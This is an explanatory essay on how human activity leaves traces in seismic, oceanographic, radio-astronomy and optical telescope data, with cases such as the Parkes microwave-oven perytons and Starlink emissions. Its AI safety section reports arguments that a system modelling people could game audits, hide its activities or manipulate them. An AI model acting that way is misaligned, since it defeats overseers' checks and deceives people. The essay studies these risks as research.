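# Human traces in physical and environmental measurement data

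## Why does it matter whether physical data contains traces of people?

On 19 July 2026, seismometers across Spain, which are mainly used to detect earthquakes, registered football supporters jumping after Ferran Torres scored the goal that won the World Cup final. The signal they recorded is a human trace, or anthropogenic signature, which is a feature of measurement data that would be absent or different if people had not acted. Human traces also appear in radio astronomy, photographs of the sky, air samples and many other kinds of data. Scientists mostly treat them as contamination but occasionally study them in their own right. Human traces also matter for AI safety, because some researchers have proposed training powerful AI systems on science alone so that the systems learn as little as possible about people. This may not work if physical data contains many human traces.

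AFP's *Spanish World Cup celebrations detected by seismic sensors after final goal* (2026) describes three bursts of vibration: one after Torres's goal, one after a later strike that the video referee disallowed, and the strongest after the final whistle. *Así tembló la Tierra cuando Ferran Torres marcó el gol*, a report by the Spanish science news agency Agencia SINC, says the signal came from the neighbourhoods and homes where people were watching, not from stadiums. The match was in New Jersey, so the ground in Cádiz and Granada shook because of events on another continent.

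### Three routes into the data

The simplest way people leave traces in physical data is by adding a signal. When a transmitter operates near a radio telescope, the telescope picks up its waves together with those from a distant galaxy and records the sum. The transmitter doesn't affect the galaxy. With the transmitter off, the telescope would have recorded the galaxy alone, so a clean version of the data could at least have existed. The jumping supporters also added a signal in this way.

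Sometimes people have changed the thing an instrument measures. Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the air, and an instrument that samples the air will measure that carbon dioxide however well it is shielded. The data contain no underlying signal free of human influence, because carbon from fuel is part of the modern atmosphere.

Measurements also reflect observers' choices about where, when and with what they measured, and how they recorded the results. About 94% of sea temperature readings from 1908 to 1941 came from buckets of water that sailors hauled on deck, and a canvas bucket left standing for three minutes can read about 0.5 °C cooler than a wooden one. *Correcting datasets leads to more homogeneous early-twentieth-century sea surface warming* (Chan, Kent and colleagues, 2019) compared 6.1 million pairs of readings that different groups of ships had taken within 300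 kilometres and two days of each other, to find groups that ran consistently warm or cold. One set of Japanese readings from the 1930s ran about 0.35 °C cold, largely because whoever digitised the logs in the 1960s dropped the figure after the decimal point, so that 17.8 became 17. Doing that to a whole collection lowers its average by nearly half a degree. Before the team corrected for such differences between groups, the northwest Pacific appeared to have cooled very slightly over the period. After the correction, it showed a warming of 0.34 °C, almost exactly what weather stations on the nearby land had recorded.

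The same tables also contain information that nobody meant to include. In the Japanese records from before 1932, the pattern of final digits fits readings that crews took in whole degrees Fahrenheit and someone later converted to Celsius. According to the US National Science Foundation's summary, *Correcting historic sea surface temperatures reveals simpler pattern of ocean warming*, most of those early readings came from fishing vessels, and naval ships supplied more and more of them as the Second World War approached. In the North Atlantic, one group of records makes up 41% of the observations from 1908 to 1912 but less than 1% during the First World War, a drop that could reveal the war to a careful reader.

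Where people looked matters as much as how they recorded what they found. Higher-income countries generated 97% of the fossil finds that entered the Paleobiology Database over the last 30 years, according to *Challenges and directions in analytical paleobiology*, so a map of known fossils partly reflects the distribution of research money. Strictly speaking, this third route includes every dataset, since people always have some reason for measuring where they do. How much those choices reveal about people surely varies a great deal.

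### What a model takes from its training data

A current AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a program repeatedly runs examples, called training data, through the function, scores the results and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the score. In many scientific uses, someone first had to label each example with the right answer, such as the shape of a galaxy, and there are never enough labels. Zhao and Ting (2026) point out in *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* that the Vera C. Rubin Observatory will catalogue tens of billions of sources, while trustworthy labels exist for only a small and often biased fraction of the objects in modern surveys.

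Self-supervised learning gets around the shortage by taking the answers from the data itself. The usual method is to hide part of a recording and score the model on how well it fills the gap. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) also lists matching different kinds of measurement and contrasting one example with another. Self-supervised learning is already common practice. *AION-1* (2025) presents models with 300 million to 3.1 billion parameters that learned by filling gaps in images, spectra and catalogue values from five large sky surveys.

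A model trained by gap-filling is given no information about which parts of a recording come from nature. Astronomers use the word "nuisance" for a factor they want a model to ignore. Zhao and Ting note that a nuisance in one task may be the thing of interest in another, and that the training methods used at large scale do not separate the factors on their own. A satellite's streak across an image is a nuisance to someone studying the galaxy behind it, but a model trained by gap-filling has to predict the streak's pixels like any others.

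Log loss is the most important scoring rule for this subject. If a predictor assigns probability P(x) to the outcome x that occurs, its penalty is log(1/P(x)), measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The penalty is 1 bit for an outcome assigned a probability of one half, 3 bits for one assigned one eighth, and zero for one assigned certainty. The average penalty is lowest when the predictor assigns the true probabilities, and this minimum is the entropy H(X), a measure of how uncertain the quantity X is.

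Mutual information is the amount by which that penalty falls when the predictor also gets to see something else. Suppose a town's seismometer is noisy in half of all hours and quiet in the rest. With nothing to go on, a model can only offer even odds, and it pays 1 bit an hour. Suppose further that the townspeople are awake half the time, and that the instrument is noisy in 90% of their waking hours and 10% of their sleeping ones. A model that receives this extra fact each hour pays about 0.47 bits. The saving, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the noise and the waking:

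I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left in X once Y is known. The measure is less arbitrary than it may look. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, asked how anyone should score the benefit of knowing Y when predicting X, and required only that repackaging X, with nothing relevant lost, should never increase the benefit. For any X with at least three possible values, they proved, mutual information is the one measure that qualifies, up to a choice of units.

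Training therefore rewards a model for picking up any human trace that makes the data easier to predict, but this does not mean the model ends up representing people. In the imaginary town, a 24-hour clock would work nearly as well as knowing who is awake, so once a model has the clock, facts about the townspeople may barely improve its predictions. (The formal measure is conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|W), which is how much Y helps predict X when W is already known.) On the night of the final, though, a clock would not have helped predict the three bursts, and information about what people were watching would have helped somewhat.

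There is also a ceiling. Let Θ stand for some set of facts about people, Z for a dataset and Z′ for a model trained on it. If the facts can reach the model only through the dataset, then

I(Θ;Z) ≥ I(Θ;Z′)

which *On Experiments* (2025) derives as a case of a more general theorem about processing data. No amount of computing power gets more about people out of the measurements than the measurements hold. The "only" is an idealisation, since people also write the model's code and choose its design. And the ceiling limits how many bits there are, without any regard to whether they concern bedtimes or psychology.

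### The case against human models

A human model is an AI system's representation of how people think, choose or judge. Much AI safety research aims to build one by having a system learn what people want from their approval or behaviour. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argued for putting more effort into systems that don't use human models.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that human models make an AI's work harder to check. Suppose a city wants an AI to design its transit network, and engineers first test the system on invented cities, where its designs look good. If the system has no model of human approval, this is good evidence that the designs are sound, since knowledge of transit is the most likely reason for them to look right. If it has a detailed model of what people approve of, it may have fitted its designs partly to that approval, and the test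 may not catch designs that look good but aren't. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that human models increase the mutual information between the system's outputs and the auditors' judgement, which makes the audit less independent. They compare this to a student who revises from past exam papers instead of the material, and whose marks rise but become a less reliable measure of what the student knows.

Leaving out human models does not remove the problem. If engineers keep rejecting odd designs and repairing the system, they will tend over many rounds to select for designs they fail to catch. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this but think the pressure is weaker because it comes from outside the system and acts less often.

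A system that went wrong might also try to hide its activities, break into supposedly secure computers or talk people into things. A good psychological model of the mistakes people make would make all of these easier. Kumar and Garrabrant think designs that model people are close to designs that manipulate them, so a fairly small departure from the intended system could lead from modelling to manipulation.

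Ordinary programming errors are a related worry. A bug could leave a system pursuing an objective without limit and with the sign reversed, so that it minimises what it should maximise. If the objective encoded what people value, the system would then aim at what they would most hate, whereas a reversed puzzle-solving objective would have no particular connection to anyone's welfare. A system that accurately encodes people's values is also a target for extortion, since an outsider can threaten those values to make it comply.

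These arguments rest on imagined cases, not experiments, and Kumar and Garrabrant say they do not mean them to be decisive. The argument about audits seems the strongest, because it does not assume the system is malicious, only that a measure tends to lose its meaning once something optimises for it. An audit becomes less reliable the more the system knows about its auditors, slightly so if it has a few stray bits of information about them and much more so if it has read everything they ever wrote.

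The amount of human information in data matters because it may be impossible to remove all of it. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even a task that seems unrelated to people contains some information about the human purposes behind it. A transit network is for human passengers, so even a statement of the problem contains information about them, and abstract puzzles contain information about their designers. They also suggest that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Physical measurements fall somewhere between those two, because nobody produced them to express anything, but people were around when the instruments were running.

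### STEM AI and davidad's test

A year later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) described the idea as a proposal called "STEM AI". The proposal is to train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and to use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a model's internal workings) to make sure it is not reasoning about anything else. Such a model might still be very good at protein folding, for example, but it should be far less able to trick people than a model with a rich picture of human behaviour. Hubinger also expected that a model that never represents people would be less likely to become a goal-seeking agent itself, since people are agents. However, he noted that it could not help with research on aligning AI with human wishes, because that research requires thinking about humans.

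The proposal relies on inspection as well as on the choice of subject matter, and leaves open how pure the data has to be. A much stricter standard came from davidad, the name under which the researcher David Dalrymple writes. davidad (2022), in *Side-channels*, argued that an AI built for a specific task cannot learn particular facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry if its training inputs would be just as likely in a quite different universe. His example is one where octopus-like minds made of silicon compounds built the AI, and where atoms obey the Bohr model, the early picture of electrons circling a nucleus on fixed orbits. (He also requires that the computer running the training be sealed off from its surroundings.)

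An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. If the inputs are equally probable in our universe and in the octopuses', seeing them does not change the odds between the two. The mutual information between the inputs and the identity of the universe is then zero. Because of the ceiling described above, it is also zero for anything trained on those inputs, however capable.

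davidad's best example is self-play in the board game Go, where a program starts from the rules and learns only from games against itself. Even here, the choice of game may be a small leak of the kind Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind, because the octopuses might never have come up with Go. His other example is a simulator that applies Newton's laws to semi-rigid objects with randomly generated shapes, which he grants is potentially riskier but more useful for engineering. The random shapes matter because one could infer a good deal about the size of human hands and legs from a simulator stocked with cups, stairs and door handles. At the other extreme, he names the training data for general-purpose models, huge collections of web text and online video that nobody took care to keep free of human traces.

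Recordings of the real sky, ground and air are neither random shapes nor web text, and how to classify them depends on two questions of fact. The first is whether traces of people exist in these archives, which astronomers and geophysicists collected for other reasons and often cleaned before release. The second is whether any such traces amount to knowledge of people. The Spanish seismometers registered a crowd's reaction to a disallowed goal, but someone who had only the ground motion and had never heard of football would see just three bumps in a line.

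## How do human transmissions get into radio telescope data?

Radio telescopes record human transmissions because most things in the sky are far fainter than even a weak transmitter. Astronomers call the human-made signals they receive radio-frequency interference, or RFI. RFI is an added signal, like the football supporters' jumping in the seismometer records.

### Why a weak transmitter looks bright

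Astronomers measure radio brightness in janskys (Jy). One jansky is 10^-26 watts per square metre of collecting area per hertz of bandwidth. Suppose a transmitter sends out a power P equally in all directions and spreads it evenly over a bandwidth B. By the time the waves have travelled a distance d they cover a sphere of area 4πd², so a telescope at that distance sees a brightness of

S = P/(4πd²B)

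A mobile phone can transmit about one watt. A one-watt transmitter on the Moon, with its power spread over 200 kHz (the spacing of FM radio channels), would measure about 270 Jy. On a satellite 500 km up, the same transmitter would measure about 160 million Jy. For comparison, *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (Sheikh, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes an observation that used two quasars (the bright cores of distant galaxies) as reference sources, and these measure about 10 Jy each.

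Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so transmissions that are strong near Earth become very faint over interstellar distances. *Low Frequency Observations of the Moon with the Murchison Widefield Array* (2012) used the Moon's reflection of Earth's radio stations to estimate that the planet leaks about 77 million watts in the FM band. At Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, the combined signal would be 19 billionths of a jansky.

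The most demanding experiments look for hydrogen from the time when the first stars and galaxies were forming. Hydrogen atoms emit weakly at a wavelength of 21 cm, and the expansion of the universe has stretched those waves, lowering their frequency to roughly 100 to 200 MHz. FM radio, aircraft and satellite links also use frequencies in this range. *The Growing Impact of Unintended Starlink Broadband Emission on Radio Astronomy* (Grigg, Tingay and Sokolowski, 2025) cites an estimate that a thousandth of a jansky of RFI in a dataset can overwhelm the hydrogen signal. The imaginary phone on the Moon would be 270,000 times brighter than that.

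Pointing a radio telescope away from a transmitter weakens the signal but may not eliminate it. A dish is most sensitive in the direction it faces, but it also has sidelobes, which are weaker patches of sensitivity in other directions. Sheikh and colleagues note that a sidelobe may weaken a signal from the ground by a factor of 100,000. Even then, the signal can register more strongly than a source straight ahead that is a millionth as bright.

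Astronomers therefore build radio observatories in remote places. The Murchison observatory in Western Australia sits in a zone 100 to 150 km in radius where the authorities restrict radio emissions. Even there, according to *The Murchison Widefield Array* (2010), FM broadcasts from towns outside the zone sometimes arrive by reflecting off aircraft and meteor trails, or when layers in the atmosphere bend them over the horizon. *SNIFFLES I* (Indermuehle and Lourenço, 2026) reports that the terrain around an Australian telescope weakens signals from the ground by tens of decibels (every 10 decibels is a factor of ten), but satellites have a clear line of sight to the telescope whenever they are above the horizon. Even on the Moon, a NASA instrument picked up shortwave transmissions from Earth, according to *Results from NASA's First Radio Telescope on the Moon* (2025).

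Some of this radio energy leaks from power converters, computers and motors as a by-product. This unintended emission has no assigned frequency, so nobody can look it up in a register of transmitters.

### The ovens at Parkes

The best-documented case of a domestic appliance appearing in astronomical data began with signals that seemed to come from the distant universe. Free electrons in space slow radio waves, and they slow low frequencies the most. A short burst from a distant object therefore reaches a telescope with its high frequencies first, and the delay at each frequency is proportional to one over the frequency squared. Astronomers use the size of the delay to calculate the dispersion measure, a count of the electrons along the path. A large value normally means that the burst has come a long way, while interference from a nearby building should show no such delay.

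Perytons were bursts of about a quarter of a second, recorded mostly by the Parkes radio telescope in New South Wales. They swept from high frequencies to low, much like a dispersed signal from space, with dispersion measures of around 400. The first known fast radio burst, which Parkes had recorded in 2001 and which seemed to come from far outside our galaxy, had a similar value of 375. If perytons came from Earth, the 2001 burst might have too.

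Astronomers already had good reasons to suspect that people caused perytons. The Parkes receiver observes 13 patches of sky at once, and perytons appeared in all of them, whereas a signal from a single distant source would not. The 25 perytons reported by then had all occurred during office hours, mostly on weekdays. But nobody knew what produced them until *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope* (Petroff, Keane and colleagues, 2015).

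In December 2014 the Parkes observatory installed a monitor that scanned for interference between 402 MHz and 3 GHz, a much wider range than the telescope's observing band around 1.4 GHz. The telescope recorded three perytons in one week of January 2015, and each time the monitor also detected emission at 2.3 to 2.5 GHz. An identical monitor at another observatory 400 km away detected similar emission only once, probably by coincidence, and a telescope in India observing the same part of the sky during the third burst detected nothing. The source was therefore at Parkes and probably involved equipment that works near 2.4 GHz, such as wireless internet or a microwave oven.

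The monitor had also logged several hundred spikes at these frequencies, mostly between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., and nearly all without a peryton, so ordinary use of an oven apparently wasn't enough to produce one. On 27 February the team heated mugs of water in the three ovens nearest the telescope, at high and low power, and recorded one peryton during a test of the oven in the telescope's tower. This was puzzling, because the tower is shielded and the dish blocks the line of sight from the tower to the receiver. The team later learned that someone had been using the staff kitchen's oven at the same time, separately from the test. A second round of tests on 12 March, with the telescope pointing where perytons were most common, produced none.

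On 17 March the team stopped the ovens by opening the door instead of letting them finish, which produced perytons about half the time. The kitchen oven produced three bright ones exactly when the door opened, with dispersion measures of 410, 410 and 400. The visitors' centre oven produced six, with values between about 190 and 260. The magnetron, the tube that generates the microwaves, emits a burst as it shuts down, and the open door lets the burst out. Petroff and colleagues could not explain why the burst sweeps in frequency, or why it lasts so long when the oven's supply voltage should die away much sooner.

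The two ovens also accounted for the older recordings. Known perytons fell into two groups, with dispersion measures near 200 and near 400. Almost all of the higher group occurred when the dish was turned so that there was a clear line of sight between the kitchen oven and the receiver.

Of the 46 perytons in the Parkes data, 16 came within seven minutes on 23 June 1998, and eight of the 15 gaps between them lasted 22 seconds, give or take 0.3. An oven set to less than full power switches its magnetron on and off, and the service manual for this model gives a cycle of 22 seconds, which the team confirmed by measurement. A person could hardly open the door by hand so regularly. The irregular gaps would then come from the cook opening the door and starting the cycle again. This explanation of the 1998 bursts is less secure than the rest of the account, because the regular bursts must have escaped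 with the door shut and the team could not reproduce that. They suggest that a piece of cooking foil may have caught in the door.

Quite a lot about the people at Parkes was therefore present in data that astronomers had collected to study the sky:

- The times of the bursts reveal working hours and weekends, with a peak around lunch.
- The two groups of dispersion measures suggest two separate devices, and the positions of the dish limit where they could have stood. One of those places was the staff kitchen.
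- The 22-second gaps are an appliance's duty cycle, which other astronomers had noticed in 2012 without knowing what it was.

A list of times is enough to show that perytons occurred during working hours and to find the 22-second spacing between them. Tracing them to the kitchen took a lot of outside knowledge, including what people do at midday and which frequencies microwave ovens use. Astronomers had that knowledge and an oven nearby, but they didn't explain perytons until 2015, four years after first describing them.

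The famous burst of 2001 still appeared genuine after the inquiry. It came at 5:50 in the morning and in only some of the receiver's 13 beams, and the dish was blocking the line of sight from the kitchen at the time.

In April 2019 the Breakthrough Listen project, which searches for signs of technology beyond Earth, used the same telescope to observe Proxima Centauri and found a possible alien transmission at 982 MHz. *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest* (2021) ranks the signal, named BLC1, among the most compelling candidates to date. BLC1 was less than 4 Hz wide, narrower than a signal from any known natural source. It lasted five hours, drifted in frequency as a signal from a moving planet would, and seemed to vanish whenever the telescope turned to a reference source. Australia had no registered transmitter at that frequency. Sheikh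 and colleagues considered cars, aircraft, satellites and space probes, but none of them fitted the drift.

They then searched the rest of the data and found dozens of signals with a similar shape, at frequencies related to those of the clock oscillators in common electronics. BLC1 was an intermodulation product, a spurious signal that appears when two others mix in a circuit. By chance, it had appeared and disappeared in time with the telescope's schedule. BLC1 reveals nothing about people except that they had some electronics nearby, and specialists needed a long investigation to establish that.

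### Satellites that leak

Perytons were rare, and an observatory can make rules about its kitchens. Satellites have made human emission a routine part of the data.

The largest survey of emission from Starlink, SpaceX's constellation of internet satellites, comes from Grigg and colleagues. They used an array of 256 small antennas at the Murchison site, a prototype station for SKA-Low, the large low-frequency telescope being built there. The array images the whole sky at once. Over about 29 days of observing in 2024, it produced some 76 million images at 24 frequencies between 73 and 328 MHz.

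The team calculated where every satellite in low orbit should be in each image and looked for a point of light there. They counted a match only if at least five points followed the track of a single pass. They made 112,534 detections of 1,806 different Starlink satellites, or 28% of those in orbit at the end of the survey. The team counted a satellite separately in every image and in each of two polarisations, so there were far fewer passes than detections. At the most affected frequencies, nearly 30% of the images contained at least one detectable satellite.

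Most of the detections were of broadband emission that probably leaked from the satellites' electronics, since the satellites have no reason to transmit it. The emission extended into bands that international rules protect for astronomy, with 13 satellites detected at 73.00 to 74.60 MHz and 703 at 150.05 to 153.00 MHz. The rules mainly govern deliberate transmissions, and whether they cover leakage is in dispute.

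Grigg and colleagues estimated the total effect by adding up the brightness of every detection and dividing by the number of time steps and polarisations. They left out frequencies where Starlink was transmitting on purpose or where they had found nothing. The mean was 93 Jy per beam, with averages ranging from 7 Jy per beam at 225.8 MHz to 312 at 170.3 MHz. A beam is the smallest patch of sky the array can distinguish, so for a point-like source such as a satellite, the value in Jy per beam is its brightness in janskys. The mean is almost 100,000 times the thousandth of a jansky that could overwhelm the early-universe signal. This comparison is rough because not all of that energy would end up in the measurement of that signal, but the strict matching rules must also have missed many satellites.

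In 2026, Indermuehle and Lourenço reported 4,629 observations of satellites from four constellations at much higher frequencies, from 1 to 26 GHz. They recorded 2,345 instances of deliberate or unintended emission, at more than 300 frequencies. One type of Starlink satellite leaked at 2,700 MHz in 76.9% of the relevant observations. They credit SpaceX with exemplary cooperation, and the company now measures its satellites' leakage in a shielded chamber before launch, although some of it appears only in orbit.

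The method behind these identifications can also turn up signs of classified satellites. A satellite's speed towards or away from the telescope shifts the frequency of its signal, as the pitch of a siren changes when an ambulance goes by, and the pattern of the shift over a pass shows which orbit the signal came from. Indermuehle and Lourenço recorded some signals that had typical Starlink frequencies but matched none of the satellites for which they had orbits. Public lists leave out classified satellites, and the two astronomers think the signals probably came from Starshield, the military version of Starlink.

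Yang, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *An Attempt to Search for Unintended Electromagnetic Radiation from Starlink Satellites*, found no such radiation using one group of antennas from the 21 Centimeter Array in Xinjiang, China. The antennas could detect nothing fainter than about 147 Jy at the relevant frequencies, and earlier studies had put the satellites' leakage there at up to about 100 Jy. The team did detect flashes over a wide range of frequencies, typically about 34 millionths of a second long, but these occurred independently of the satellites. The strength of the flashes varied 100 times a second. Mains current in China completes 50 cycles a second, and a faulty power line can spark on both halves of each cycle, so the team attributed the flashes to high-voltage lines near the telescope.

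Satellites can emit radio waves long after anyone has stopped using them. In June 2024 the ASKAP telescope in Western Australia recorded a pulse of at least 300,000 Jy that lasted less than 30 billionths of a second. In *A nanosecond-duration radio pulse originating from the defunct Relay 2 satellite*, James, Deller and colleagues (2025) report that the image of the source grew fainter as they added antennas from further out in the array. This happens when a source is so close that its waves are still noticeably curved when they arrive. They used the curvature to calculate a distance of about 4,500 km, and the only known object in the right place was Relay 2, a NASA communications satellite that went out of service in 1965. Plausible causes of the pulse are a spark from built-up static electricity and the impact of a tiny meteoroid. The pulse counts as a human trace because people put the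 satellite there, but it isn't evidence of human activity in 2024.

### Broadcasts, and whether their content survives

Four of the Starlink satellites in the survey by Grigg and colleagues reflected an FM broadcast at 99.70 MHz, which made them appear to be transmitting at that frequency. A 10-kilowatt transmitter in Geraldton, a town about 300 km from the telescope, broadcasts at 99.70 MHz, and in each pass the signal was strongest when the satellite was closest to Geraldton. The International Space Station appeared at the same frequency.

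The astrophysicist Steven Tingay said in *Surprise discovery of radio signals could help track space junk* (Sturmer, Cominos and Alderson) that his team had found such echoes earlier, soon after switching on the Murchison Widefield Array, a larger telescope at the same site, in 2013. *Aussie boffins can detect orbiting SPACE JUNK using rock gods' radiation* (The Register, 2013) identified one of the radio stations as Triple J, a national youth station. Curtin University, where Tingay works, described the reflected broadcasts as pop songs and talkback radio.

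Whether the songs and talk are in the data depends on how the telescope stores it. As *FM Backscatter* (2017) explains, an FM station encodes sound by changing the frequency of its transmission. The frequency rises and falls with the sound wave, and a receiver recovers the sound by tracking those changes. *Measuring the global 21-cm signal with the MWA-II* (2023) had to model the reflections of some 171,000 stations off the Moon. It assumed that the frequency moves by up to 75 kHz either way and that the sound contains pitches up to 15 kHz. A standard rule then gives a signal width of about 2 × (75 + 15) = 180 kHz.

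The survey's images show that an FM station was on the air, on which frequency, and roughly where, but they don't preserve the sound it broadcast. Capturing pitches up to 15 kHz takes at least 30,000 samples a second, or 60,000 in two seconds. The images averaged the received power over two seconds, in channels 28.9 kHz wide. A station 180 kHz wide covers about six of these channels, which leaves six numbers for each polarisation every two seconds. FM encodes sound in the way the frequency changes over time, and those six numbers don't record the order of the changes. The total power doesn't reveal the sound either, because an FM transmitter puts out the same power whether it is carrying a song or silence. At most, the way the power spreads across the channels gives a rough idea of how loud the programme was.

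Astronomers average measurements to detect faint signals. Random noise falls with the square root of the bandwidth multiplied by the observing time. In the Xinjiang search, averaging about 8,000 measurements reduced the noise from 4,430 Jy to 49 Jy.

Raw voltages are the electrical signal from the antennas before any averaging, so they preserve the waveform. Capturing an FM signal 180 kHz wide takes about 180,000 samples a second (each a pair of numbers). The Murchison Widefield Array can store 1.28 million a second for each of its channels, so it can easily record an FM programme, provided the signal is strong enough to stand out from the noise.

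Palmer, Hennessy and colleagues (2019), in *Surveillance of Space using Passive Radar and the Murchison Widefield Array*, showed that the waveform of a broadcast does survive. They had set up a receiver in Adelaide to record the local stations directly, intending to look for the same broadcasts reflected off the Space Station. They then found that the telescope, despite its remote location, was receiving Geraldton and Perth directly, so its own recording contained both the original and the echo. They searched for delayed, frequency-shifted copies of the Geraldton broadcast, using the delay to work out how far the signal had travelled and the shift to work out how fast the reflecting object was moving. In 11 minutes of data they found an airliner at cruising altitude, meteors about 100 km up, and the Space Station.

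Hennessy, Rutten and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing the Capabilities of the Murchison Widefield Array as a Passive Radar*, did the same with a transmitter at Mount Gambier, more than 2,500 km from the telescope. They warn that the precision of the distances depends on the audio being broadcast, and that some programmes make poor radar signals. What the station was playing therefore measurably affects the data. Matching an echo to a known original is still easier than listening to it, because matching can use one to three seconds of signal at a time, while a listener needs every instant to be clear. The direct signal from Geraldton was good enough to serve as the original, so it would be more promising to listen to than the echoes.

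Researchers have recovered digital messages from radio telescope recordings. The voltages from the Xinjiang search contained a transmission from ORBCOMM, an older communications constellation, and Yang and colleagues decoded enough of it to read the satellite's identification number. In *Detection and characterisation of Starlink VHF TT&C emissions at 137.055 MHz* (2026), Yang, Zhao and colleagues reexamined the same recordings and found two messages from a Starlink satellite. These came from a backup radio link that reports a satellite's condition to its operators about every 100 seconds. *Detection of intended and unintended emissions from Starlink satellites* (2023) had already reported strong deliberate transmissions from Starlink at the Murchison site, but in averaged images, which show a transmission as a flash without preserving its content.

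Each of the two messages lasted about a second and contained 81 bytes. Both passed the built-in check for transmission errors, and their serial numbers were consecutive, 3441186 and 3441187. SpaceX has not published the format, so the team relied on an outsider's partial reconstruction of it and guessed that 24 unexplained bytes gave the satellite's position and velocity. They tested the guess against the predicted orbits of all 11,305 active satellites in a public catalogue. The predicted position of one satellite, Starlink-32838, was within 5.5 km of the decoded position, and the next closest was 187 km away. Starlink-32838 had been flying more than 100 km below the other satellites launched with it and had just begun to climb.

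The team estimated that the stronger message would measure 9.23 million Jy at a distance of 1,000 km. By the formula at the start of this section, a transmitter spreading its power evenly over the signal's 42 kHz would need only about a twentieth of a watt to be that bright at that distance.

Few archives contain recordings of this kind because the files are enormous. The 42 minutes from Xinjiang take up 2.2 terabytes. Indermuehle and Lourenço reduce each minute's 3.6 gigabytes of raw voltages to 15.4 megabytes of power spectra, less than half a percent of the size. The spectra show which satellite passed over and the frequencies it emitted, but the reduction would erase a message like the ones from Starlink-32838.

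## What do satellites leave in telescope images?

Satellites reflect sunlight as well as leaking radio waves, and the reflection appears as a bright streak in telescope images of the night sky. Like radio interference, the streak adds signal to the data, and it can hide the stars in the pixels it crosses.

### How a streak forms

A telescope turns to follow the stars while its shutter is open, so each star's light builds up on one spot. A satellite in low orbit moves about 15 degrees against the stars in a standard 30-second exposure, according to Rubin Observatory, a survey telescope in Chile. Rubin's camera has a field of view 3.5 degrees across, so a satellite crosses it in about seven seconds and usually leaves a line from one edge of the image to the other.

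Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, a scale on which lower numbers mean brighter objects and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100. A satellite at magnitude 7 is just too faint to see with the naked eye, but it is about six million times brighter than the faintest stars that Rubin can detect in one exposure. The satellite moves at half a degree a second, crossing about 9,000 of the camera's pixels every second. Each pixel therefore receives far less light than it would from a star of the same magnitude, but still enough to show an obvious streak.

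Streaks are most common near twilight because the telescope has to be in darkness while the satellite is in sunlight. Suppose a satellite is directly overhead at height h, and the Sun is an angle θ below the horizon. If R is the Earth's radius, 6,378 km, the satellite is outside the Earth's shadow when

(R + h) cos θ > R

A satellite directly overhead at 550 km, a typical height for Starlink, stays sunlit until the Sun is 23 degrees below the horizon. At 1,000 km, it stays sunlit until the Sun is 30 degrees below. Astronomers count the sky as fully dark from 18 degrees, so satellites overhead remain visible for a while after that and reappear before dawn. Those low in the sky on the Sun's side stay lit for longer. This is a problem for searches for asteroids that approach from the Sun's direction, which can be seen only in twilight.

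The width of a streak depends mostly on focus. Telescopes focus on infinity, and a satellite a few hundred kilometres away is close enough to be blurred. Kandula, Kelvin and colleagues (2025), in *Report on LEO satellite impacts on ground-based optical astronomy*, the product of a workshop on Rubin's satellite problem, give the width θ_eff as

θ_eff² = θ_atm² + (D_sat² + D_mirror²)/d²

where θ_atm is the blur from the atmosphere, D_sat and D_mirror are the sizes of the satellite and the telescope's mirror, and d is the distance between them. For Rubin's 8.5-metre mirror and a satellite two metres across, the width is about 3.3 arcseconds at 550 km and 1.9 at 1,000 km (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). A star's image at Rubin is typically about 0.7 arcseconds wide. Faint light also extends much further on either side of a streak, where it is hard to remove and can pass for the dim outskirts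 of a galaxy.

Brightness is harder to predict because it depends on the satellite's materials and on the angle of each surface. Rough surfaces scatter light in all directions, while flat ones such as solar panels can act as mirrors and produce a brief glint. SpaceX gives its satellites a mirrored underside that normally reflects sunlight past the Earth and into space. A satellite's height has little effect on the brightness of its streak. A lower satellite is closer and therefore brighter, but it is also more out of focus and moves faster, and these effects nearly cancel. Kandula and colleagues report a simulation in which lowering a Starlink constellation from 550 to 350 km made the streaks only 5% more intense, and 40% fewer bright satellites crossed Rubin's field of view.

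### How many images contain streaks

The longest record comes from the Hubble Space Telescope, which orbits at roughly 500 km and so has many satellites above it. For *The impact of satellite trails on Hubble Space Telescope observations* (2023), Kruk, García-Martín and colleagues searched images from 2002 to 2021 with help from volunteers and a machine-learning program. They found satellite trails in 2.7% of individual exposures, which typically lasted 11 minutes. The fraction rose over time.

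Streaks are much more common in images from SPHEREx, a newer NASA space telescope that maps the sky in infrared light, than in Hubble's. SPHEREx's exposures last just under two minutes, but its field of view is 11 degrees by 3.5, whereas Hubble's covers a tiny fraction of one square degree. In *SPHEREx confirms predictions for artificial satellite trail pollution in Low Earth Orbit*, Borlaff, Marcum and colleagues (2026) inspected by eye 6,000 SPHEREx images from May to September 2025 and found at least one streak in 73.3% of them, with an average of 2.18 per image. Four people who examined the same images typically differed by about 0.4 streaks, and some streaks were probably missing because the telescope's software stops recording a pixel when its brightness jumps.

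The result is also a good test of the forecasts. Before SPHEREx began its survey, the team's model predicted about 2.42 streaks per image for a population of 20,000 satellites and pieces of debris. An improved version with more realistic debris sizes gives 2.19.

The number of satellites in orbit grew from about 2,000 in May 2019 to over 14,000 in February 2026, according to Hainaut's *Large or bright satellite constellations* (2026). Dead satellites and debris bring the total to more than 32,000 objects. By November 2026, SpaceX alone had more than 11,000 satellites in orbit, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026).

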